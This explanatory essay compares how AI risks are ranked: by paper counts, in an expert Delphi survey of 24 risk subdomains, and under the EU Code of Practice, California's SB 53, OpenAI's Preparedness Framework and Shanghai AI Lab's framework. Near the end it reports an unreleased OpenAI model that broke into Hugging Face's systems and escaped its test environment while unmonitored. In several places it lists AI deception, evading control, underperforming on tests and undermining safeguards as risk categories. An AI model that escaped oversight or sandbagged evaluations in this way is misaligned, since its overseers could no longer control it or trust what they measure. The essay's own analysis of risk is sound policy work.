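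Comparing the number of papers on dung beetles and human extinction is a poor way to measure how much research helps to prevent extinction. It is more useful as evidence that paper counts don't measure importance, since dung beetles have 20 times as many papers but matter less than the survival of humanity. Beetles are easy to find, and zoologists have well-tested ways to study them and journals that publish the results. Bostrom says the biggest existential risks don't suit standard research methods. He worries that new money would go mostly to minor risks that existing disciplines can study in familiar ways, which is close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's point about easy progress.

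### Attention as evidence of importance

Paper counts contain some information about importance. Many researchers choose a topic because they think it matters, and they often know more about it than the people who count their papers. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding each of the three companies they studied. The share of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, while AI systems became far more capable and the risks more serious, and the two trends are probably related.

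Health research gives some idea of how well research attention indicates a problem's importance. Among Gillum and colleagues' 29 conditions, 405 pairs differ in funding. In 286 of these pairs (71%), the better-funded condition also has the larger burden. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so someone who knew only the budgets could make a useful guess about which disease was worse, but would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

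The health data also show evidence of altruism. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that rich countries do at least twice as much research on the diseases of poorer countries as their own burden from those diseases would predict.

Paper counts are probably a less reliable guide to importance for AI risks than for diseases. The NIH can look up how many years of life are lost to each disease, and Congress has pressed it to take those figures into account. AI researchers have no such figures, so they rely more on their own judgement and on one another's. A risk could have the same paper count whether a thousand researchers each examined the evidence and chose it, or ten did and the other 990 followed because the datasets were there. The first case would be strong evidence that the risk matters, and the second would be much weaker evidence.

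### Why importance can't be calculated from the count

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose that the number of papers on a risk is the product of four things:

papers = importance × ease × funding × visibility

Ease means how readily a researcher can get a publishable result, and visibility means how much the risk is in the news and in people's minds. Here are three risks with invented scores:

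| Risk | Importance | Ease | Funding | Visibility | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that insult people | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| AI-assisted fraud | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 30 |

Insults and fraud have the same number of papers, though fraud is two and a half times as important. Biological weapons are the most important of the three and have the fewest papers. A reader can't work out the importance of fraud from the last column alone, because many combinations of four scores multiply to 60. She would first have to measure the other three scores, then divide 60 by their product (60 / (3 × 2 × 2) = 5). More papers or a more accurate count wouldn't replace those measurements.

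In this model, if two risks are equally easy to study, equally well funded and equally visible, those three factors cancel out, and the ratio of their paper counts equals the ratio of their importance. Two kinds of fraud that the same researchers study with the same data might come close to meeting these conditions, but fraud and biological weapons don't.

In practice, the factors affect one another. Funders also care about importance, for example. If they gave money in proportion to it, importance would enter the product twice, and a risk that was three times as important would get nine times as many papers. The count would then put the risks in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them. Visibility can rise after a popular film or a real accident, but only the accident gives some evidence that the risk is likely.

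## Do the most discussed risks match those experts judge most severe?

The most discussed risks mostly do not match those experts judge most severe. Three in five taxonomies mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, a category that experts rate among the five most severe AI risks. The other four appear in fewer than half of the taxonomies.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Some of the study's researchers also built the repository. The experts saw the repository's definitions before rating the subdomains, so their severity ratings can be compared with document coverage for each subdomain.

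### How the experts gave their ratings

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing others' reasons helps experts notice when they have misunderstood a definition. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

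Each expert rated only the risks she claimed to know about. For each of these, she divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, an online chart from the MIT group that ran the study, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. Here are three of the ten, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
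|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or collapse of privacy in a society |
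| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied.

The points give two measures. One is the chance of catastrophe, which is the average number of points that experts put on level 5. The other is mean severity, an average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

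0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

Mean severity also depends on likelihood. A risk that will probably cause no harm gets a low score however bad its worst case is, so the measure is closer to expected harm than to severity in the ordinary sense.

The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify those efforts, so two experts could have had quite different policies in mind.

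The scale did not suit the welfare of AI systems, because none of its ten kinds of harm is a harm to an AI system. The instructions were to adapt the column on human rights, which experts found difficult. Saeri and colleagues leave AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. The comparisons with document coverage below also omit it, so they cover at most 23 risks.

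### What they found

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
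| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

In total, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining these figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, if terrorists started a pandemic with the help of an AI system that its developer had rushed to market, that single event could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. Because the risks aren't independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated as 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, as it could for 18 independent risks of 10% each.

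With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and worse jobs, and concentration of power. The table shows how much the chance fell for seven risks. Its figures of 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article about the study.

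| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

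The largest drops in percentage points were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high number may have more room to fall. The last reason can't explain everything, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm start at about the same level, but mitigations cut the first by more than half and the second by less than a third. One expert thought developers could reduce the competition between them quite easily, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company and using it to police one another. Another expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy regardless.

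The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Severity next to document coverage

Here are the top five risks by each measure:

| Place | Share of taxonomies that mention the risk | Mean severity according to experts |
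|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair discrimination (63%) | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) |
| 2 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) | Competitive dynamics (3.49) |
| 3 | Loss of privacy (56%) | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (3.49) |
| 4 | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | Concentration of power (3.47) |
| 5 | Disinformation and surveillance at scale (51%) | False or misleading information (3.44) |

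Only weapons appear in both columns. Two sets of five risks picked at random from 23 would share about 1.1 on average (5 × 5 / 23), so an overlap of one is no better than chance. Ranked by document coverage, the five risks experts consider most severe come 2nd, 8th, joint 10th, 19th and 20th. Their average place is about 12th, the middle of a list of 23.

This is slightly surprising, because the people who write taxonomies overlap with the people who judged severity. Scott McLean led the 2023 review of risks from artificial general intelligence, one of the repository's sources, and co-wrote the Delphi study. Many of the study's authors also served on its panel. But people who write a taxonomy try to be complete, so they include mild risks as well as severe ones.

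To compare longer rankings, statisticians often use Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the risks by each measure, find the difference d between each risk's two ranks, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of risks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If the two orders are identical, every d is zero and ρ is 1. If one order is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. Unrelated orders give a value near 0.

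The calculation below ranks eight risks by their chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Three risks tie at about 17%, so each gets a rank of 5, the average of places 4, 5 and 6.

| Risk | Document coverage | Chance of catastrophe | Rank by coverage | Rank by catastrophe | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 21% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 17% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
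| Concentration of power | 41% | 18% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 17% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 13% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Governance failure | 27% | 14% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 22% | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 17% | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 66, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 66) / (8 × 63) = 0.21. (Ties make the formula slightly inexact, but the exact value is also about 0.2.)

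That is a weak correlation, and dangerous capabilities account for more than half of the 66. If Slattery and colleagues had combined this subdomain with AI pursuing its own goals, the merged category would appear in 51% of the documents. It would rank second by coverage and presumably first by chance of catastrophe, which would raise ρ to 0.78 across the seven remaining categories. The same data can therefore produce a weak or a strong correlation, depending on whether these two categories are separated.

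Both numbers are uncertain. With seven unrelated items, chance alone gives a ρ at least as far from zero as 0.78 about one time in 20. Also, most of the eight risks are ones that experts consider especially severe, and leaving out milder risks can hide a correlation, just as height seems to matter less in basketball if you watch only professionals. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can repeat the calculation for all 23 risks.

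Laws and research papers seem to match the experts' judgements no better than taxonomies do. Experts gave concentration of power and environmental harm more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, yet both are among the five subdomains the mostly American governance documents cover least. None of the five subdomains those documents cover most is in the experts' top five. Silva and Oduro found hardly any conference papers mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.

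### How many experts each risk has

The number of experts who claim to know about a risk is a rough measure of how much attention it gets. In the Delphi study, 163 of the 272 experts felt able to rate lack of transparency and 155 felt able to rate governance failure. Only 58 rated toxic content, 51 rated the devaluation of human effort, and 34 rated environmental harm. The average expert claimed to know about roughly eight risks.

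This measure disagrees with document coverage. For the 23 risks, Σd² is 2,273, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2,273) / (23 × 528) = −0.12.

The correlation between number of experts and coverage is slightly negative, but two random rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero more than half the time, so the measures are best treated as unrelated. Transparency ranks first by number of experts and 17th by coverage, while weapons rank 16th and second. Hardly any taxonomy mentions multi-agent risks, yet they have 109 experts, more than privacy or discrimination.

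The number of experts per risk isn't a good guide to severity either. The median risk had 100 experts, and of the five risks with the highest mean severity, only dangerous capabilities had more.

Some of these numbers reflect how Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel. They looked for people who work on AI risk or AI governance, so an environmental scientist who studies data centres' water use might never have heard about the survey. That would make environmental harm look more neglected among researchers than it is.

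Ratings from fewer experts are also less precise. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts rated, implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If the 34 experts who rated environmental harm disagreed as much, the 95% interval around their average of 17% would run from about 8% to 26%. Environmental harm could then rank among the most or the least dangerous risks in the study.

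The standard deviation of 27 points is larger than the average of 21.5%. You could get roughly those figures if a fifth of the experts said 75% and everyone else said 8%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the averages don't represent a consensus.

### A difference of 0.05

The first and fifth risks differ by 0.05 points in mean severity. If experts on false information had moved an average of five of their 100 points from "substantial" to "severe", that risk's mean would have risen from 3.44 to 3.49, tying it for first place. The order within the top five is therefore almost no evidence of which of those risks experts consider more severe.

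A larger problem is that the scale treats each step from one level to the next as equal, whereas the losses grow about a hundredfold or more with each step. Suppose that a typical minor harm costs $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion. Then consider two invented risks:

| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity | Expected loss |
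|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | $0.5 billion |
| Risk B | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.5 | $200 billion |

The two have the same mean severity, but the expected loss from risk B is about 400 times as large.

A milder version of this happened in the study. False information and weapons have almost the same mean severity (3.44 and 3.49), but experts thought catastrophe was much more likely from weapons (21.0%) than from false information (12.8%). The means are close because experts expected the less-than-catastrophic outcomes of false information to be slightly worse than those of weapons. Similarly, one expert on discrimination gave a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm, and no chance of catastrophe. Her answer works out to a mean severity of 3.3, not far below the top five risks.

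*AI Priority Risk View*, the researchers' own interactive ranking from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts risks by chance of catastrophe by default. That is the better default for anyone who cares about expected harm, because catastrophic outcomes account for most of it. On this measure, false information drops from fifth place to eighth or lower, behind environmental harm, AI pursuing its own goals, and governance failure.

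### What counts as a catastrophe

Experts could count a risk as catastrophic if it met any of several thresholds, such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global loss of privacy. This top level has no upper limit, so the death of everyone on Earth falls in the same category as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

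The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cause more than that in damage each year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and an expert who expected a $50 billion loss, which falls in that gap, asked which level to choose.

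Experts also seem to have disagreed about whether to add up ordinary losses. Comments on fraud and cyberattacks refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion spread over five years, and say that current losses already exceed it. An expert who reads the scale this way should put nearly all her points on "catastrophic", while one who imagines a single great disaster might put almost none there. This could explain part of the wide spread in the answers.

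It also affects what the headline figure means. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites American dam safety guidelines as examples. That comparison is persuasive if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less so if it is five years of fraud losses added together.

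### Causes, effects and similar names

Some of the 24 risks mainly cause other risks, and experts differed in how they rated these. One expert gave competitive dynamics a higher rating after deciding that many disasters could result from companies cutting corners in a race. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its harms belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but a risk will score higher if the experts rating it tend to follow the first. The high rating for competitive dynamics may therefore include harm that is also counted under weapons or dangerous capabilities.

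The same issue could explain why only 21% of the taxonomies mention competitive dynamics. An author who lists harms to people may not count a race between companies as a harm.

The experts didn't always keep to the definitions, either. Some who explained their ratings for false information wrote about scams and about propaganda that keeps governments in power, which belong under fraud and disinformation. If many others had the same things in mind, part of the score for false information reflects those two categories, and it might not belong in the top five.

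### What experts worry about

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, from the full list of 24. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it | Share of taxonomies that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 26.8% | 60% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% | 41% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 22.1% | 51% |
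| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 21.6% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 26% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even weapons were picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. Three of the five also rank in the top five by mean severity. The biggest mismatch with the taxonomies is pollution of the information ecosystem, where personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared picture of reality. It ties for fourth among the experts' concerns but for 21st by document coverage.

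Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that were on their minds but outside their own fields, or that they care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance. One expert who chose it described a slow, silent loss of people's critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse, and a scale based on deaths, financial losses and collapsed institutions over five years would miss most of that harm.

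So it isn't clear that overreliance belongs near the bottom. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who consider it overlooked, could cite its eighth place, while someone who disagrees could cite its 20th.

### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, some after a colleague had nominated them, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or a public form that allowed people to nominate themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues say this may have made the panel more concerned than experts in general. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

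Self-selection could change the ranking if it raised some ratings more than others. This may have happened, because the experts rated only their own fields, and people in some fields may be more alarmed than people in others. At least 129 of the 163 experts on transparency did not rate environmental harm, so the difference between those two scores partly reflects who rated each risk. A fairer comparison of two risks would use only the experts who rated both.

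The ratings also date from late 2025. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a snapshot of a rapidly changing field, and the same experts might well rate the risks differently now.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say this makes the comparison difficult. They add that their averages are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That margin is large enough to turn 20% into 2%. They also concede that specialists in a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

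As with self-selection, the ranking would stay the same if experts exaggerated every risk by the same factor, but they may have exaggerated some more than others. Experts can check their estimates for fraud and cybercrime against past losses, whereas dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals have little such history. If experts exaggerate more when they have little data, the ranking puts these newer risks too high. Experts could instead underrate dangers that nobody has seen yet.

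Vasco Grilo raised a further objection in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they wouldn't change much, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks and may just have become associated with them because people now use it for almost everything. No author had replied by 24 July 2026.

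One expert had raised a similar problem during the study, asking whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. Her example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't pay for, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula.

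Saeri and colleagues could answer Grilo by asking experts how probable each harm is with AI and without it, then subtracting the second probability from the first. This would probably change the ranking of the risks as well as their scores. Criminals committed fraud before they had AI, so some of the expected losses from fraud would be subtracted. The risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals would keep its full score, because it doesn't exist without AI.

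## How do laws and AI companies choose which risks come first?

Laws and company policies on frontier AI set written criteria for which risks come first. A risk might qualify, for example, because it could kill more than 50 people in a single incident. The number of papers about a risk is not one of these criteria. Lawmakers and companies do read the literature for evidence, but more papers help a risk qualify only if they give reason to think it meets the criteria.

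The resulting priorities look quite different from the rankings by share. Biological weapons qualify as a priority under all four schemes below, although they are the main topic of only one safety paper in Silva and Oduro's corpus. None of the schemes automatically gives priority to unfair discrimination, the risk mentioned in the most taxonomies.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a way to do this that companies can choose to follow. Every company that signs the code must assess four "specified" risks:

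- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model helps people to cause attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

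The company must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. Literature reviews are one of eight sources of information the code suggests, along with incident databases and expert interviews.

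The company then checks each risk against the AI Act's definition. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Six other characteristics help the company to decide:

- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use the model.
- It can strike faster than anyone can respond.
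- It can set off other systemic risks.
- The damage is hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can do disproportionate damage.

The code gives no weights or pass mark for these characteristics, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same risk. It also doesn't show how the four specified risks scored. Samwald and colleagues say only that they considered the types, characteristics and sources of risk, as well as international approaches. Readers therefore can't check why the list includes manipulation but not concentration of power, which experts rated among the five most severe risks.

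### California's thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines its risks with numbers. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it is the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, with effect from 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risks". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits these to foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

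- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. If criminals closely supervised a model while it carried out a $2 billion cyberattack, the attack wouldn't meet the second condition, although it would fall under cyber offence in the EU's code.

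The law's harm thresholds are political choices, and they changed while the bill was going through the legislature. A committee of the California State Assembly analysed an earlier version that set the threshold at more than 100 people. The law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but that review doesn't include the harm thresholds.

### OpenAI's five criteria

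OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for. A capability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before major releases, if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
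- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021 and without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

None of the five asks how likely the harm is, so even a very improbable disaster could pass if it had a plausible pathway.

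Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for five others, which it calls "research categories": long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that the risks didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI had already been rating its models on persuasion, so measurement can't have been the main obstacle. Recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

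OpenAI has since started covering manipulation again to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document published in May 2026, adopts the EU's four specified risks, which include manipulation, and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The law can therefore require companies to address risks that their own criteria leave out.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was still the latest published version in early December 2026, but OpenAI plans to change it. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out in August that its upcoming Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite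 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

### How bad is bad enough?

The thresholds differ enormously. This table includes the "catastrophic" level from the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues for comparison:

| Source | People | Money | Money divided by people |
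|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Expert survey, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

An incident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

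The last column shows how much financial loss each source treats as equivalent to one victim. The expert survey counts a loss of $100,000 as equal to one death, while OpenAI's definition requires about a thousand times as much per victim. Risks that mainly cause financial loss therefore reach a given level of severity much more easily in the survey. Because of differences like this, two organisations could agree completely about what AI will do and still put different risks first.

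### Another developer's choices

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that also builds AI models, uses looser criteria. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) selects risks for their potential for rapid escalation, severe harm to society and unprecedented scope. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
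- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For most of these areas, the laboratory sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at which development or deployment should stop. It tested persuasion by checking whether conversations with a model shifted the opinions of people or of other models. Most of the 18 models it tested were in the yellow zone. It also tested collusion but didn't assign it a zone, because that risk depends on more than a single model's capabilities.

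Both developers cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. They differ on persuasion, which Shanghai AI Lab tests and the other developer has dropped. Their criteria can't fully explain this, since both require severe harm. They seem to disagree about how much damage persuasion could do, or about whether testing models is a good way to deal with it.

### What OpenAI's framework leaves out

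Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared version 2 with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository:

| Treatment in the framework | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of some of the risks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; governance failure; dangerous capabilities |
| Research on some of the risks | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
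| Neither | The other 18, including discrimination, privacy, false information, fraud, overreliance, loss of human agency, and concentration of power |

Coverage is partial even in the top row. The framework includes biological weapons, for example, but not lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework asks for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks. That is true by number of categories, but a count of categories, like a count of papers, doesn't measure how important each risk is. Experts rated two of the three evaluated subdomains, dangerous capabilities and weapons, among the five most severe, and these two had the highest chance of catastrophe of the five. The omission of concentration of power and false information, also in the top five, is therefore more worrying than the total of 18.

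OpenAI also has other safety policies, so it may address risks that the framework omits. For instance, OpenAI says it still studies persuasion and investigates influence operations.

### Biological weapons and gradual loss of skills

Suppose that AI could help a novice to make a known pathogen, and that years of reliance on AI could leave workers unable to do their jobs without it. The two risks fare very differently:

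| Test | Biological weapons | Gradual loss of skills |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Specified, so every signatory assesses it | Included only if the company judges it systemic |
| SB 53 | Passes if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured | Fails |
| OpenAI: plausible | Passes | Arguable |
| OpenAI: measurable | Passes | Fails if the test has to be of the model alone |
| OpenAI: severe | Passes | Possibly passes, on economic damage |
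| OpenAI: net new | Passes if novices couldn't do it with 2021 tools | Arguable, since older technology also erodes skills |
| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Probably fails |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Passes | Fails on rapid escalation |

Loss of skills could do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If 100 million workers each produced $2,000 less a year, the loss would be $200 billion a year. But it probably fails OpenAI's last criterion, because the loss builds up slowly and people can relearn a skill, at least while someone can still teach it.

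Dependence on AI would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if it led to a sudden disaster. Suppose pilots have come to depend on an AI system, the system fails, and 200 people die because the crew can't fly the aircraft by hand. This single incident meets the law's threshold for deaths, but the model hasn't helped to make a weapon, done something that would be a crime if a person did it, or evaded anyone's control.

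The EU's code leaves the most room for the risk that people lose skills. This loss would affect society as a whole, it grows with the number of users, and it may be hard to reverse. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because people can also get out of practice by using older ones. A company could answer that better models take over more kinds of work and therefore erode more skills. But the company makes this judgement about its own product, and adding a risk means more work for it.

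The World Internet Conference's approach would keep both risks, with tests before deployment for biological weapons and long-term monitoring for loss of skills.

### Should a risk have to be measurable?

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management, which includes setting criteria, determines which kinds of impact get emphasised. Requiring risks to be measurable may favour those people have already studied. Tests exist for those risks, so companies track them, pay for better tests and learn more about them. A risk without a test may never be tracked or studied in this way. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the website LessWrong, makes a related objection to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework, arguing that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

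OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons lends some support to this worry. The company moved them to its research categories partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. This restriction limits who can do the research but doesn't change how many people a nuclear weapon could kill. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These are a better reason because they make the harm less likely.

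The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, a risk OpenAI tracks, but the model also escaped from its test environment. That escape is closer to two of OpenAI's research categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

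Still, heavy research on a risk isn't enough to make it a tracked category. Discrimination isn't tracked, even though researchers have studied it for years and have many ways to measure it. Companies do track biological weapons, despite the lack of conference papers on them. Measurability matters most among risks that meet the other criteria. If two of these are equally severe, the one that is easier to test for may be tracked and the other left out.

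Requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible can exclude slow risks more directly. A loss of $200 billion a year for ten years is ten times as large as a single $200 billion disaster, but only the disaster is sudden. One defence of the requirement is that people have time to react to slow harm, so there is less need to prevent it before a model's release. This holds only if somebody is watching for the harm and can act when it appears.

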